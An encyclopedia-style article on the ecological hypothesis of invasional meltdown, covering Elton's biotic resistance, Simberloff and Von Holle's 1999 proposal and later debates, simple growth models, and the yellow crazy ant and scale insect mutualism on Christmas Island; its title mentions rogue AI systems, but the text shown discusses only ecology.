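# Invasional meltdown: how invasive species help one another, and whether rogue AI systems could do the same

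## Introduced species, and why newcomers were expected to get in one another's way

Invasional meltdown is the hypothesis in ecology that when people bring many new species to a place, the newcomers help one another settle and spread, and make one another's effects worse, so that invasions speed up. The ecologists Daniel Simberloff and Betsy Von Holle named it in 1999. They were arguing against the older, more intuitive expectation that a place fills up and that each species that settles there makes life harder for the next to arrive.

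Ecologists call a species introduced if people have carried it to a new place, on purpose or by accident. It becomes an invader if it establishes itself and spreads or becomes abundant. *The impacts of biological invasions* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2025) treats an invasion as introduction followed by establishment and spread. Transport comes before these stages and impact, loosely speaking, comes after them.

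A species can fail at any of the steps. To be transported, it has to be picked up and survive the trip, which happens more easily than one might think. The Oxford zoologist Charles Elton, whose *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958) is the classic book on the subject, once accidentally carried chafer beetles from Wisconsin to Britain in some acorns. A friend of his brought in beetles inside the buttons of an Egyptian shirt. Introduction means release or escape into the open, and people can sometimes prevent it. Simberloff and Ricciardi note in *Foreword to Chapter Six* (2020), their commentary on Elton, that Britain still keeps out the Colorado potato beetle despite occasional incursions.

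To become established, an introduced species must breed and keep up its numbers without new arrivals. The climate, a lack of food, or the species already there may prevent that. People can also prevent it if they act quickly. The American muskrats that escaped from fur farms in Britain and Ireland never numbered more than a few thousand, and trappers had killed them all by the mid-1930s. Elton recorded that the traps on two Scottish river systems killed 945 muskrats and 5,783 native animals.

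Spread can also stall, as it did when hard winters checked a South American water plant, *Azolla filiculoides*, in southern England. An impact may also fade without human intervention. Canadian waterweed appeared in Britain in the 1840s, and by the 1860s it grew so thickly at Cambridge that barges needed extra horses. It then declined across the country, and neither Elton nor anyone since has found out why.

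Impact is listed last for convenience, but Haubrock and colleagues note that some impact occurs at every stage. They use the word for any measurable change that an introduced species causes, good or bad. A species may therefore help another newcomer long before anyone thinks of it as a pest.

Colonisation pressure is the number of species that people bring to a place in a given time, whether or not those species establish. Suppose one in ten establishes. If shipping doubles and brings twice as many species, twice as many will establish, even though the place has become no easier to invade and no newcomer has helped another. A rising count of invaders is therefore poor evidence that a place has become easier to invade or that newcomers are helping one another, unless one also knows how many species were arriving.

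### How ecologists score an interaction

Ecologists describe the relationship between two species with a pair of signs, one for the effect on each. A plus means the species does better when the other is present, a minus means it does worse, and a zero means it is unaffected.

Mutualism is +/+. Eucalyptus trees invaded parts of Spain with the help of root fungi that had come with them; the fungi supply the trees with soil nutrients and live on their sugars. When one species eats or infects another, the relation is +/−. In Wytham Woods, near Oxford, the American grey squirrel kills the European sycamore by stripping its bark, and both species are introduced. Competition is −/−. Elton's example was a pair of European sawflies that reached the eastern United States in the 1880s. Their larvae live inside wheat stems, and only one larva per stem survives to maturity, however many eggs the stem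 holds. The two species ended up with ranges that barely overlap.

That leaves commensalism (+/0), which benefits one species and doesn't affect the other. Clean examples are hard to find, and Ricciardi and Simberloff (2025) include some impure ones in *Revisiting invasional meltdown*. The alewife, a small plankton-eating fish, feeds on the larvae of the zebra mussel. Strictly, this is +/−, but the mussels produce so many young that the loss hardly matters to their population, so Ricciardi and Simberloff class the relation as virtually +/0. They also conclude that one invader can help another by being eaten by it.

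The signs refer to whole populations, and a fight that an observer sees may not change the numbers of either species. Starlings in American towns drove bluebirds and flickers from their nesting sites, and both birds became less common there, but Elton thought their overall populations were safe enough. He also pointed out that two species may compete for nesting sites even when there are plenty of others nearby for the loser.

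An effect is direct when one species acts on another, for example by eating or pollinating it, and indirect when it passes through a third species or the physical habitat. The bluegill, a North American sunfish introduced to ponds in the west of the continent, eats dragonfly nymphs. The nymphs eat the tadpoles of the American bullfrog, which is also introduced there, so more tadpoles survive where there are bluegill. The fish's indirect effect on the tadpoles is positive because it is the product of two negative effects, that of the fish on the nymphs and that of the nymphs on the tadpoles.

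Introduced species can also do harm indirectly, and these effects are easy to miss. Elton knew that the grey squirrel had replaced the native red squirrel over much of England, but not how, and he cited the case to show how little anyone understood competition. Simberloff and Ricciardi report that a large part of the answer is squirrelpox, a virus that grey squirrels brought with them and pass to red squirrels, which die of it.

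### Elton's "ecological resistance"

Elton argued in 1958 that a newcomer arrives in a place already crowded with other species. He had studied Wytham Woods, an unremarkable piece of English countryside of less than two square miles, for over twelve years, and he and his colleagues had already recorded about 2,500 species of animals there. A newcomer there finds the breeding sites occupied, its food being eaten by other species, and the available cover sheltering other animals, some of which will eat it. Elton compared it to an immigrant looking for a job and a house in a big city. He called these obstacles "ecological resistance", but admitted that the phrase "largely describes ignorance and not knowledge". Ecologists now use the term biotic resistance, which means that species already present hinder newcomers by competing with them, eating them or infecting them.

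Elton's best illustration is the white dead-nettle, a successful woodland plant in the Caucasus. It has probably grown in England for hundreds of years and is abundant there on roadsides, field edges and waste ground, but it has never spread into the woods. Most of Britain's introduced plants also live in places that people have cleared or simplified. Elton inferred that rich natural communities keep them out. But these plants may simply grow best on disturbed ground, and he admitted that he did not know what stopped the dead-nettle.

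Later in the book Elton offered six lines of evidence that simple communities are easier to upset, and easier to invade, than rich ones. Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020), in *Foreword to Chapter Eight*, show that some have held up better than others. Two were that equations for one predator and one prey species predict wild swings in numbers, and that such pairs tend to go extinct in the laboratory. But in 1973 the theorist Robert May showed that adding complexity to model food webs makes them, on average, less stable. Elton also pointed to the scarcity of insect outbreaks in tropical rainforest, a claim he later withdrew. Tropical forests do have few invaders so far, but ecologists who have studied the question mostly attribute this to the small number of arrivals and the large amount of forest that is still undisturbed.

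Two more of his arguments were that small islands, which have few native species, suffer more from invaders than continents do, and that farmland suffers more than woodland. Both patterns are real enough, but neither shows that the number of species is the cause, since islands and farms are unusual in many other ways.

The orchards are better evidence of resistance. When growers in Nova Scotia changed the fungicide they sprayed against apple scab, scale insects multiplied enormously on the bark. The old spray had killed the scale insects along with one of their predators and one of their parasites, while the new one killed only the predator and the parasite. DDT did something similar for the European red mite by poisoning its enemies and sparing the mite. These pests had come from abroad, and their numbers surged when the sprays killed their enemies. But this resistance depended on a few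 particular enemies, so it is little evidence of whether having many species is protective in itself.

### From native residents to a general rule

Elton was thinking mainly of native species holding off foreign ones, but the argument also applies when the residents are foreign. An invader that has settled also eats, takes up space and carries diseases, so the next arrival has to cope with it too. The sawflies in the wheat stems are an example. If such cases are typical, every successful invasion adds to the resistance, and newcomers should increasingly get in one another's way.

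Competition theory makes the point precise. Suppose a place could support *K* individuals of a newcomer if nothing else lived there. Let each individual of resident species 1 use up as much of the newcomer's room as α₁ newcomers would, and let there be *N*₁ of them, and so on for all *S* resident species. A few arriving newcomers will then increase only if

*K* > α₁*N*₁ + α₂*N*₂ + … + α*ₛN*ₛ

In a toy example, each resident species can reach 100 individuals on its own, and each individual takes half as much room from other resident species as from its own (α = 0.5). *K* is also 100 for the newcomer. With one resident species, there are 100 resident individuals, and the newcomer can get in if its own α is below 1. Two resident species settle at about 67 individuals each, or 133 together, so the newcomer needs an α below 0.75. With ten resident species, there are about 182 individuals, and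 the newcomer needs an α below 0.55. As resident species accumulate, a newcomer that could once have got in may no longer be able to.

In 1990 the American ecologist Ted Case explored models of this kind with far more varied communities, and the general result held. As Ricciardi and Simberloff summarise it, new species establish at a lower rate as the number of resident species grows. The number of introduced species should therefore climb over time and then level off, provided that colonisation pressure stays about the same. Under meltdown, the number would climb at an increasing rate.

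The result is sound, but it follows rather directly from the models' assumption that species compete. Every α is positive, which means that every resident hinders the newcomer and none helps it. A community of such species is almost bound to become harder to invade as it gains more of them. The models show what to expect if newcomers mostly compete, but they don't test whether newcomers do.

When researchers assemble small communities that differ only in the number of species, the richer ones tend to be harder to invade, but surveys of natural vegetation often find more introduced species where there are more native ones. Levine and D'Antonio, who reviewed this conflict in 1999, attributed the survey results mostly to other conditions that vary with diversity. Good soil, for instance, suits both native and introduced species. This explanation seems right, and it is compatible with Elton's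 mechanism. But it weakens his rule of thumb, because the number of native species in a real landscape may be a poor guide to where invaders will turn up. Simberloff and Ricciardi conclude that the relation varies with the site, the group of organisms and the scale of the survey, and that where it exists it can be positive or negative.

Ricciardi and Simberloff say that resistance slows newcomers and holds down their numbers, but that many get in anyway.

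### The opposite idea was also old

Elton himself had noticed that introduced species could help each other. In 1927 he drew attention to European starlings in New Zealand that were spreading the seeds of the English blackberry. The birds got food, and the plant was carried to new ground. He did not build a theory on this. His 1958 book on invasions contains another possible example. In the cleared lands of Malaya, a thatch-grass, a field rat and a mite that transmits scrub typhus all flourished together, and none of the three was native. Elton quoted this as evidence that simplified habitats are easy to invade, and did not ask whether the three species had helped one another.

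The entomologist Francis Howarth came closer to a general claim in *Impacts of alien land arthropods and mollusks on native plants and animals* (1985), which reviewed the more than 2,000 species of insects and other arthropods, and about 30 land snails and slugs, that people had brought to Hawaii. He reasoned that an introduced species can create new niches, or ways of making a living, that a native or another newcomer may then fill. He also stressed how much damage a mixture of foreign species could do "acting in concert". This is quite close to the later hypothesis, but it was largely conjecture. Howarth himself said the data were too limited to fully assess the impact of any of these species, let alone their combinations.

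In *Ecological Imperialism*, first published in 1986, the historian Alfred Crosby asked why Europeans and their crops, animals and diseases had taken over so much of the Americas, Australia and New Zealand. He used the term "portmanteau biota", which Crosby (2004), in *Explanations*, defines as the Europeans and all the organisms they brought with them. Its members, he wrote, "did not function alone, but as a team". Settlers imported honeybees to pollinate their crops, for example. Less obviously, Crosby also connected the slaughter of the buffalo on the Great Plains with the spread of venereal disease, through so many steps that it is hard to see how anyone would test the connection. He thought the team worked well because its members had evolved together in the Old World, in conflict as well as cooperation.

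Crosby's account is persuasive as history, but the pattern he described has other explanations. The same ships repeatedly carried all these species from the same part of the world, so colonisation pressure was very high. Crosby himself stressed that predators, parasites and disease normally limit any population, and a species that crosses an ocean may leave many of these behind. Cattle, clover and rats could all have prospered in New Zealand for these reasons without helping one another. The honeybee in the orchard is stronger evidence of help than the success of the whole group, because in that case we can at least say which species helped which, and how.

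## What invasional meltdown claims, from its weakest to its strongest sense

Simberloff and Von Holle looked for cases like the honeybee in the orchard, where one can name both the helper and the helped. Simberloff had told Von Holle, his new doctoral student, about an idea that excited him, that two invaders together might have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects. In an interview for *Revisiting Simberloff and Von Holle 1999* (Sridhar 2017), Von Holle said she searched the ecological literature for examples, she or Simberloff telephoned the researchers for details, and they wrote most of the paper during workshops in Santa Barbara, California. She believes the name came out of a brainstorming session there. It was modeled on "mutational meltdown," a term from genetics for the process in which a small population accumulates harmful mutations, shrinks because of them, and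 then accumulates more because it has shrunk.

Simberloff and Von Holle (1999), in *Positive Interactions of Nonindigenous Species*, counted published reports of introduced species affecting one another. Helpful interactions were at least as common in these reports as harmful ones. Many involved animals that pollinate plants or carry their seeds, or species that alter the habitat. Simberloff and Von Holle also found little evidence that introduced species were holding back further invasions by interfering with one another.

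This result is weaker than it may sound, because a tally of reports counts a trivial interaction the same as a decisive one. Von Holle was also searching for synergism, and may have found more of it than a neutral search would have. But earlier authors had written mostly about competition, so the literature was probably biased in the opposite direction. Simberloff and Von Holle ended their title with a question mark, and said that researchers had rarely determined whether these interactions mattered at the population level.

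Their definition, which Ricciardi and Simberloff quote in full, has two parts. The first describes a process in which a group of introduced species "facilitate one another's invasion in various ways", which makes them more likely to survive or to have an impact, and may make the impact larger. The second begins with "Thus" and describes the result as an "accelerating accumulation of introduced species and effects". But the process doesn't guarantee that result, because two invaders could help each other for a century without making it easier for a third to invade.

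Later definitions often keep only part of the original definition. Simberloff (2015), in *Two's company?*, quoted the part describing the process, left out the part about acceleration, and concluded that simple pairs, such as an introduced plant and its introduced pollinator, fit the original definition. The glossary entry for *invasional meltdown* from IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, describes impacts that grow through cascades and feedback loops, and doesn't mention the number of invaders.

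### Four claims under one name

The weakest claim is that one invader helps another. To support it, a researcher has to show that the second species establishes more often, grows more numerous, spreads faster or has more impact because the first is there. Von Holle's example comes from Cape Cod in Massachusetts, where the soil is dry and poor and few introduced plants grow. She found many introduced plants directly under black locusts, introduced trees that add nitrogen to the soil. This suggests that the locusts helped the other plants, but the locusts might have grown on the better patches to begin with. A researcher would have to plant or fell some locusts to be sure.

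*Zebra mussel beds*, a study of invasive goby fish from the Black and Caspian Sea region, also called for experiments, since observations alone can produce spurious correlations. The gobies seemed to benefit from living among zebra mussels, because the extra prey there more than made up for the added difficulty of catching it. The researchers still did not regard a relation between a few species as crucial evidence of meltdown, which they took to concern whole communities.

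A stronger claim is that two invaders help each other, and testing it requires measuring the effect in both directions. Von Holle looked for a benefit to the locusts from the Cape Cod plants and has not found one. She told Sridhar that most field researchers document the help in one direction and stop. In 2025, Ricciardi and Simberloff could still cite relatively few experimentally proven cases of mutual help.

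The third claim is that a secondary invasion has occurred, meaning one that could not have succeeded unless an earlier invader had changed the place first. *Secondary invasion* (O'Loughlin and Green, 2017) requires the later species' success to be "completely contingent" on the earlier one. The earlier invader must have removed or weakened something that held the later species back, such as a predator or a competitor, or supplied something that was missing, such as a pollinator. The paper calls a species that needs no such help a primary invader. The same species can be a primary invader in one place and a secondary invader in another. The giant African land snail entered the rainforest of Christmas Island only where introduced ants had wiped out the land crabs, but it has invaded many other places without that kind of help.

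O'Loughlin and Green call the snail's case "true entry", because the snail couldn't get into the forest beforehand. In "population release", the species that benefits is already present but scarce, like a foreign clam in a Californian harbour that became abundant only after an introduced crab ate its native competitors. As evidence of either, they want to know when each species arrived, how its numbers changed, how it affected the others, and how the whole community changed over time.

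Population release is hard to distinguish from an ordinary delay. *Mimosa pigra*, an introduced shrub in tropical Australia, spread little for a century and then spread dramatically. Introduced water buffalo became established in the area at about the time the dramatic spread began, and the shrub's rate of spread closely tracked their numbers. But the ecologist who studied the spread attributed it to floodwater carrying the seeds. O'Loughlin and Green leave the question open, which seems right because this kind of correlation can't settle it.

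Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Secondary invasion re-redefined*, thought the test much too narrow. They argued that most communities are open to invasion, and that surprisingly few species that could physically live in a place are completely shut out of it. By their count, only two of O'Loughlin and Green's examples, the snail and the clam, might pass. They proposed calling such cases "invader-contingent" and using "invader-facilitated" for the more common cases where a species gets help but would have got in anyway.

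O'Loughlin and Green (2018), in *Secondary invasion un-undefined*, replied that they had picked examples without attempting a review, so nobody yet knew whether such invasions were common or rare. They added that population release already covers species that can get in. This answer works only if "success" means becoming abundant, because nothing had ever kept the clam out of the harbour. Under that definition, the strict test is worth keeping because it identifies the cases in which stopping one invasion would have prevented another.

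O'Loughlin and Green also disagree with the founders about one-way help, reserving "meltdown" for species that depend directly on each other. Suppose an introduced plant can invade only if a certain introduced insect pollinates it. If the insect also needs the plant, that could be meltdown, but if the insect thrives on other flowers, they would call the plant's success only a secondary invasion. Ricciardi and Simberloff report, however, that the founders explicitly counted commensalism (+/0) as meltdown in their 1999 paper. O'Loughlin and Green's version is therefore narrower than what the founders meant. Oddly, Von Holle herself has since leaned towards it. She told Sridhar in 2016 that the effect running back from the helped species to its helper "would be the invasional meltdown part".

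It isn't clear that reciprocity matters much to the pace of invasion. For invasions to speed up, the help has to reach species that have yet to establish. That can happen without reciprocity if species A helps B establish, B helps C, and C helps D. A plant and a pollinator that depend entirely on each other, by contrast, may not help any other species establish.

In its strict and strongest sense, invasional meltdown means that facilitation among several invaders is strong enough to make invaders and their impacts accumulate at an increasing rate. To support this claim, researchers need records of arrivals and establishments over time, and evidence that facilitation caused the acceleration. To show that impacts are also synergistic, meaning that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones, they need to compare places with neither invader, with each alone, and with both.

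Ricciardi and Simberloff concede that ecologists have rarely demonstrated such an acceleration. One possible example they give is a web of eleven Eurasian species in North America. European buckthorn, a shrub, and the European nightcrawler, an earthworm, benefit each other. The buckthorn feeds two crop pests, the soybean aphid and a fungus that attacks oats. The aphid feeds an introduced ladybird, a ground beetle and a parasitic wasp, and the earthworm probably helped a flatworm that preys on it to invade. Some of these links are assumed, including the claim that the aphid made its enemies more abundant across the region. Even if every link holds, the web doesn't show that new species are establishing faster than they used to.

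### Why an accelerating count cannot prove facilitation

An illustration with invented numbers makes the difficulty exact. Let *S* be the number of introduced species established in a place and *A* the number that arrive each year. An arriving species has a chance *p* of establishing if no other introduced species is there, and each one already established changes that chance by *b*. Then

d*S*/d*t* = *A*(*p* + *bS*)

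A negative *b* means that established invaders hinder newcomers on balance, and a positive *b* means that they help. Take *A* = 10 and *p* = 0.1, and start with no introduced species. If *b* = 0, one species establishes each year, which makes 50 after 50 years. For any other *b* the solution is

*S*(*t*) = (*p*/*b*)(e^(*Abt*) − 1)

With *b* = −0.001, there are about 39 species after 50 years, and growth is slowing as the count approaches a ceiling of 100. With *b* = 0.002, there are about 86, and a newcomer's chance of establishing has risen from 10% to about 27%, which is a meltdown at least in the number of species.

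Now set *b* back to zero, so that no species helps another, and let arrivals grow continuously by 2% a year as trade expands. Arrivals are then 10e^(0.02*t*) a year, one in ten establishes, and the total is

*S*(*t*) = 50(e^(0.02*t*) − 1)

Setting *b* = 0.002 in the earlier solution gives the same expression. The two histories have the same count in every year, so no analysis of the count alone could tell them apart, however long the record.

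The two explanations differ in how many species arrive but fail to establish. With facilitation, 500 species arrived over the 50 years and 17% established. With growing trade, about 859 arrived and 10% established. A researcher who knew how many species arrived could distinguish the two explanations, but species that arrive and die out often leave no record.

Even a rising success rate wouldn't prove facilitation. If people cleared more land each year and *p* rose by 2% a year as a result, the same curve would appear with constant arrivals and no facilitation. Facilitation can also occur without producing that curve. If *b* stays at 0.002 while arrivals fall from 10 a year to 5, at a rate that exactly offsets the facilitation, one species establishes every year and the count rises in a straight line.

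Ricciardi and Simberloff accept the main point and say that colonisation pressure should be the null model, the explanation to rule out before invoking facilitation.

### The exchange of 2006

Simberloff reviewed the evidence in a 2006 article, *Invasional meltdown 6 years later*, and the ecologist Jessica Gurevitch published a commentary on it. Ricciardi and Simberloff later wrote that the first issue in the controversy was whether help to individuals changes a population.

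Helping individual plants or animals may often not increase their population. Suppose a plant drops a thousand seeds on ground with room for ten seedlings. If an introduced bee doubles the seed crop, there will still be ten seedlings. The bee raises the plant's numbers only if a shortage of pollination was limiting them, and finding that out takes a lot of work. Likewise, ants that drive predators away from scale insects won't make the scale insects more numerous if something else, such as food, was limiting them. This objection is correct, and it applies to many of the reports that Simberloff and Von Holle counted.

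Simberloff replied in 2015 that ecologists have mostly not proven population effects for competition and predation either. His complaint about a double standard is fair, and it is a reason to be warier of treating biotic resistance as the default, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence for meltdown.

Gurevitch and Simberloff also debated how much facilitation matters compared with other influences on an invasion. An invader may gain a little from a neighbour and far more from having left its parasites behind, which ecologists call enemy release. In a field experiment for her doctorate, Von Holle compared several possible causes of invasion success and found that the most important was propagule pressure, roughly the number of individuals or seeds that arrive. The experiment mainly challenged biotic resistance, but a strong effect of numbers also poses a difficulty for any theory that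 centres on relations between species. More recently, the meta-analysis *Neutral interactions among non-native plants are common* found that plants invading together mostly have little effect on one another, though facilitation became more common as the number of introduced species rose.

Von Holle thinks the exchange may have come too early, because interactions this complicated take far more than five or six years to uncover. This defence was reasonable in 2006, but it is less convincing now that Ricciardi and Simberloff, a quarter of a century after the original paper, still describe demonstrations of the full process as rare. They allow that meltdowns may really be rare, but suggest that demonstrations could also be scarce because a meltdown takes so much work to document.

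Simberloff asked in the full title of his 2006 article whether "meltdown" was an unfortunate metaphor. By 2015 he was complaining that many authors used it for any place with a lot of invaders, or even for a single invader with large effects. Others had taken it to mean a nuclear meltdown and insisted on a chain in which each event triggers further events. The founders were partly responsible for the confusion, because the mutational meltdown they had in mind, a term from genetics, is also a runaway process and ends in extinction. Simberloff described the original idea in 2006 as a self-accelerating replacement of native communities, "perhaps to the point of no return". The word suits that idea, but it is a poor name for simpler interactions such as a bee visiting a flower, which most of the evidence more closely resembles.

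### Five mechanisms, and whether the wider idea can fail

In 2025 Ricciardi and Simberloff widened the concept into a family of hypotheses, with five mechanisms that may work separately or together. The original proposal is only one of these.

| Mechanism | How it works | Support, as Ricciardi and Simberloff rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised facilitation | Introduced species, whatever their origins, help one another establish and multiply | Limited: many pairs, few transformed communities |
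| Keystone facilitation | A single invader changes a key resource and so helps many others | Yes |
| Coevolved species assembly | Successive introductions reunite species that evolved together, which harm one another less and help one another more | Yes |
| Punctuated meltdown | Bursts of facilitation alternate with periods of little change | Limited |
| Native/non-native chains | Invaders help one another through chains that may include native species | Yes |

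The evidence behind a "yes" here is mostly that particular invaders help others or alter a community, which is much weaker than evidence that ecologists have watched invasions accelerate. The rating for coevolved species looks generous. Ricciardi and Simberloff say that researchers have rarely tested this hypothesis formally, and they cite a 2018 review that found less support for meltdown among species with a shared history than among species without one. In a simulation, by contrast, introducing a group with a shared history raised the invasion rate, but a simulation can only show that the mechanism could work.

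There is more concrete evidence that one invader can help another through a native species. In south-eastern Australia an introduced seaweed, *Caulerpa taxifolia*, causes a native clam to push itself partly out of the sediment. The exposed shell gives other organisms a hard surface to settle on, including a second invasive seaweed, *Codium fragile*, which doesn't occur there without *Caulerpa*. A survey of only direct contact between the two seaweeds would have missed this effect.

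A possible example of punctuated meltdown comes from Hawaii. An African grass, *Melinis minutiflora*, replaced the native vegetation over large areas by making fires larger and more frequent. More nitrogen then became available in the soil, which favoured the grass further. Eventually the nitrogen supply fell back and the grass declined, but an introduced tree took over instead of the native plants. So one invader's dominance can end without the native vegetation recovering. This sequence alone doesn't establish whether the grass helped the tree.

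These changes make the idea more realistic and, taken as a whole, harder to refute. The 1999 version predicted that invaders would accumulate at an increasing rate, so it would have failed for any place where arrivals held steady and the number of invaders levelled off. Under the wider concept, that levelling may be a pause. Ricciardi and Simberloff write that meltdowns can be "interrupted, perhaps indefinitely", and it is hard to see how anyone could distinguish a meltdown that has stopped indefinitely from one that has run out or met lasting resistance. If *b* in the growth equation may change size and sign at any time, some history of *b* will fit almost any record of invader numbers.

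Their reply to a critique of the Great Lakes case has the same drawback. DeVanna and colleagues argued in 2011 that the lakes had not undergone a meltdown, because one group of mussels provided most of the help, the mussels helped native species about as often as introduced ones, and the species they helped did not go on to help others. Ricciardi and Simberloff answer that the original definition permits a single dominant helper, and that help to native species counts against a meltdown only if those species then resist newcomers. They are right about the definition. They admit there is little evidence that the species the mussels helped went on to help others, although they offer one example. But a hypothesis compatible with all three observations predicts less than one that rules some of them out.

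In their defence, Ricciardi and Simberloff explicitly model their wider concept on biotic resistance, which is just as elastic. Nobody abandons biotic resistance because one invader gets through. The separate mechanisms are also easier to test than the whole concept. If one keystone facilitator is responsible, removing it should make it harder for later arrivals to establish, unless its changes to the habitat persist. If shared history matters, species from the same region should establish more often than an equal number of unrelated species arriving at the same rate. Proponents of punctuated meltdown could predict what kind of disturbance will end a pause.

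Ricciardi and Simberloff propose testing such ideas on whole small ecosystems, such as ponds, experimental islands or communities of microbes in flasks. Flasks are especially useful because the experimenter decides what arrives and when, so *A* is known and the failures can be counted. Von Holle also thought an experiment would be the best way to study how the order of invasions matters, but when Sridhar spoke to her in 2016, she had not seen one done.

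## Two invaders that feed and protect each other: ants and scale insects on Christmas Island

Ecologists on Christmas Island have poisoned one invader across whole patches of forest and observed what happened to the others. The island is an Australian territory of about 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean, south of Java, and rainforest covers roughly three-quarters of it. The dominant animal on the forest floor is the red land crab, which eats fallen leaves, seedlings and many of the small animals it finds. Where the crabs are common, the ground between the trees is open and half bare.

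The yellow crazy ant arrived between 1915 and 1934 (Stork, Kitching and colleagues, 2014, *The impact of aerial baiting for control of the yellow crazy ant*). For more than 50 years it lived in small, scattered populations and did no obvious harm. In 1989, ecologists found a supercolony, a huge network of nests with many queens and workers that tolerate one another. Supercolonies spread from the mid-1990s, and by 2001 they covered about 25 square kilometres, a quarter of the island's rainforest. Stork and colleagues cite densities of up to 2,254 foraging ants per square metre.

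The ants' food supply probably changed. Scale insects are small insects that suck sap from stems and leaves and excrete the surplus sugar as honeydew. The ants climb the trees to collect it, and they chase away the scale insects' enemies. The Conversation's *A tiny wasp could save Christmas Island's spectacular red crabs from crazy ants* compares this to people guarding livestock. More ants protect the scale insects better, and more scale insects produce more honeydew, so each population can help the other grow. The ants' main partner is the yellow lac scale, though they also tend several kinds of soft scale.

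Ricciardi and Simberloff describe the scale insects as recent arrivals when the supercolonies formed, which would explain why the supercolonies took so long to form. But *Invasional "meltdown" on an oceanic island* (O'Dowd, Green and Lake, 2003) called the lac scale "cryptogenic", meaning that it was unclear whether the insect was native. If it were native, the ant's main partner would not be an invader. Later work places its native range in Southeast Asia, which mostly settles the question. When it arrived still matters, because a long delay can end for reasons other than the arrival of a partner, as the mimosa in northern Australia may show.

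### From dead crabs to dying trees

The ants kill crabs by spraying formic acid over their eyes and mouthparts, and a crab usually dies within two days. The ants then eat it and nest in its burrow. Only large numbers of ants can do this, so surveyors measure ant density by laying eleven ten-centimetre-square cards along a 50-metre line and counting the ants that run onto each card in half a minute. A total of 37 marks a supercolony dense enough to wipe out the local crabs. O'Loughlin and Green (2015), in *Invader–invader mutualism influences land snail community composition and alters invasion success*, recorded averages of 434 in supercolonies in the dry season and 195 in the wet. Ants that live alongside the crabs can therefore eliminate them if there is enough honeydew to support a supercolony.

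Crabs also die when their yearly migration to the sea takes them through a supercolony. Some areas of forest have lost their crabs this way without ever having had a supercolony, and ecologists call these areas "ghosted". O'Dowd and colleagues reported in 2003 that the ants had killed an estimated 10 to 15 million crabs, a quarter to a third of the population.

To measure what this did to the forest, they chose six one-hectare sites that the ants had overrun in the previous year or two. They paired each with an uninvaded site of similar structure within 200 metres. In the dry seasons of 1998 and 1999, they examined five 16-square-metre plots at every site and pulled down branches from five canopy trees.

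| Measure | Invaded forest | Uninvaded forest |
|---|---|---|
| Crab burrows per 80 m² | 2.3 | 95.7 |
| Dead crabs per 80 m² | 51.8 | 0 |
| Ground covered by leaf litter | 87% | 43% |
| Seedlings per 80 m² | 1,376 | 45 |
| Seedling species per 80 m² | 22.2 | 6.3 |
| Scale insects per 20 cm of stem | 114.7 | 8.2 |
| Sooty mould on stems (scale of 0 to 4) | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Canopy trees with dieback | 51% | 18% |

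On the ground, seedlings and dead leaves accumulated because hardly any crabs were left to eat them. In the canopy, the scale insects drained sap from the trees, and the leaves were coated in honeydew that the ants did not collect. Sooty moulds grow on honeydew and reduce photosynthesis, which may have weakened the trees further.

The study compared existing sites, so the supercolonies might have formed where the trees were already sick or already carried many scale insects. The pairing of sites makes that less likely, as does the finding that the mix of canopy trees did not differ between invaded and uninvaded sites. Earlier experiments also provide independent support for the changes on the forest floor. When researchers removed crabs from plots of 25 square metres, seedlings and litter responded in much the same way without ants.

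The evidence that scale insects kill trees is more correlational. O'Dowd and colleagues wrote only that the outbreaks "appear to cause dieback". Their best evidence is that the damage was concentrated in the Tahitian chestnut, *Inocarpus fagifer*, which was especially heavily infested with lac scale. At two invaded sites, it made up 21 of the 24 dead standing trees but only about a quarter of the living ones. The uninvaded plots held about 64 chestnut seedlings and the invaded plots only 10, even though the invaded plots had thirty times as many seedlings overall. This is what one would expect if the lac scale was causing the damage, but it would take an experiment to be sure.

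The ant invasion seems to have severely reduced the number of emerald doves, which feed on the ground, but its effect on white-eyes, small birds that eat scale insects, is unclear. In *Effects of an alien ant invasion on abundance, behavior*, Davis, O'Dowd and colleagues (2008) counted 9 to 14 times fewer doves in invaded forest, but more white-eyes. Stork and colleagues found fewer white-eyes in untreated invaded forest than elsewhere, though their samples were small.

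### Taking the ants away

Abbott and Green (2007), in *Collapse of an ant-scale mutualism in a rainforest on Christmas Island*, tested whether the scale insects depended on the ants. They spread toxic bait over patches of forest of 9 to 35 hectares and left other patches unbaited. Within 11 weeks, ant activity in the baited patches had fallen by 98 to 100%, and within a year the scale insects had vanished from the canopies of the three tree species studied. On one species, *Barringtonia racemosa*, the scale insects also declined where the ants remained. The experiment therefore shows an effect of the ants on the scale insects living on the other two species, the Tahitian chestnut and *Syzygium nervosum*.

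The poison probably did not kill the scale insects directly. In canopy samples from *Syzygium*, Stork and colleagues caught an average of 28 scale insects per tree in untreated invaded forest, 40 where a helicopter had dropped bait only days before, and 4 where people had spread bait by hand one or two years earlier. These were different sites, but the numbers fit a slow decline after the loss of the ants better than they fit direct poisoning.

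There is less published evidence that the ants depend on the scale insects. Stork and colleagues found that trees with more of one tended to have more of the other, but the numbers of one accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the other (on a logarithmic scale). O'Loughlin and Green report that nobody has seen a supercolony form without an outbreak of scale insects. They also cite a large field experiment, then unpublished, in which ant numbers fell steeply once the ants could no longer reach the scale insects.

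Together, these findings are good evidence that the ants and scale insects help each other, and that this help affects whole populations. Gurevitch's objection that helping individuals may not make a population larger therefore hardly applies here.

### Snails in the forest

The crabs had also been holding back other newcomers. People brought the giant African land snail to the island deliberately, but in intact rainforest the crabs ate it. Green, O'Dowd and colleagues (2011) modelled the snail's spread at 750 sites across 135 square kilometres over seven years, and found that ant supercolonies raised the probability of invasion 253-fold. If this is a plain ratio of probabilities, the chance of invasion in the comparison forest was below 0.4%, because a probability can't exceed 1. Snails were also more likely to invade a site if they already occupied neighbouring sites, so each patch the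 ants opened up became a source of snails for the next.

Experiments supported the proposed mechanism. Researchers tethered giant snails on the forest floor, and in intact forest the crabs soon found and ate them. The ants killed crabs but left snails alone. Green and colleagues report that snails in supercolonies survived 115 times longer than snails in intact forest and were 20 times as abundant.

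The most persuasive evidence of a secondary invasion came from the control programme. Where baiting had suppressed the ant supercolonies and crabs had returned, snails were far less likely to invade than where the ants remained. Green and colleagues give the figure as 0.79%, apparently meaning 0.79% as likely. Managers chose sites to save crabs, not at random, but it would be hard to explain such a large reversal by earlier differences between the sites.

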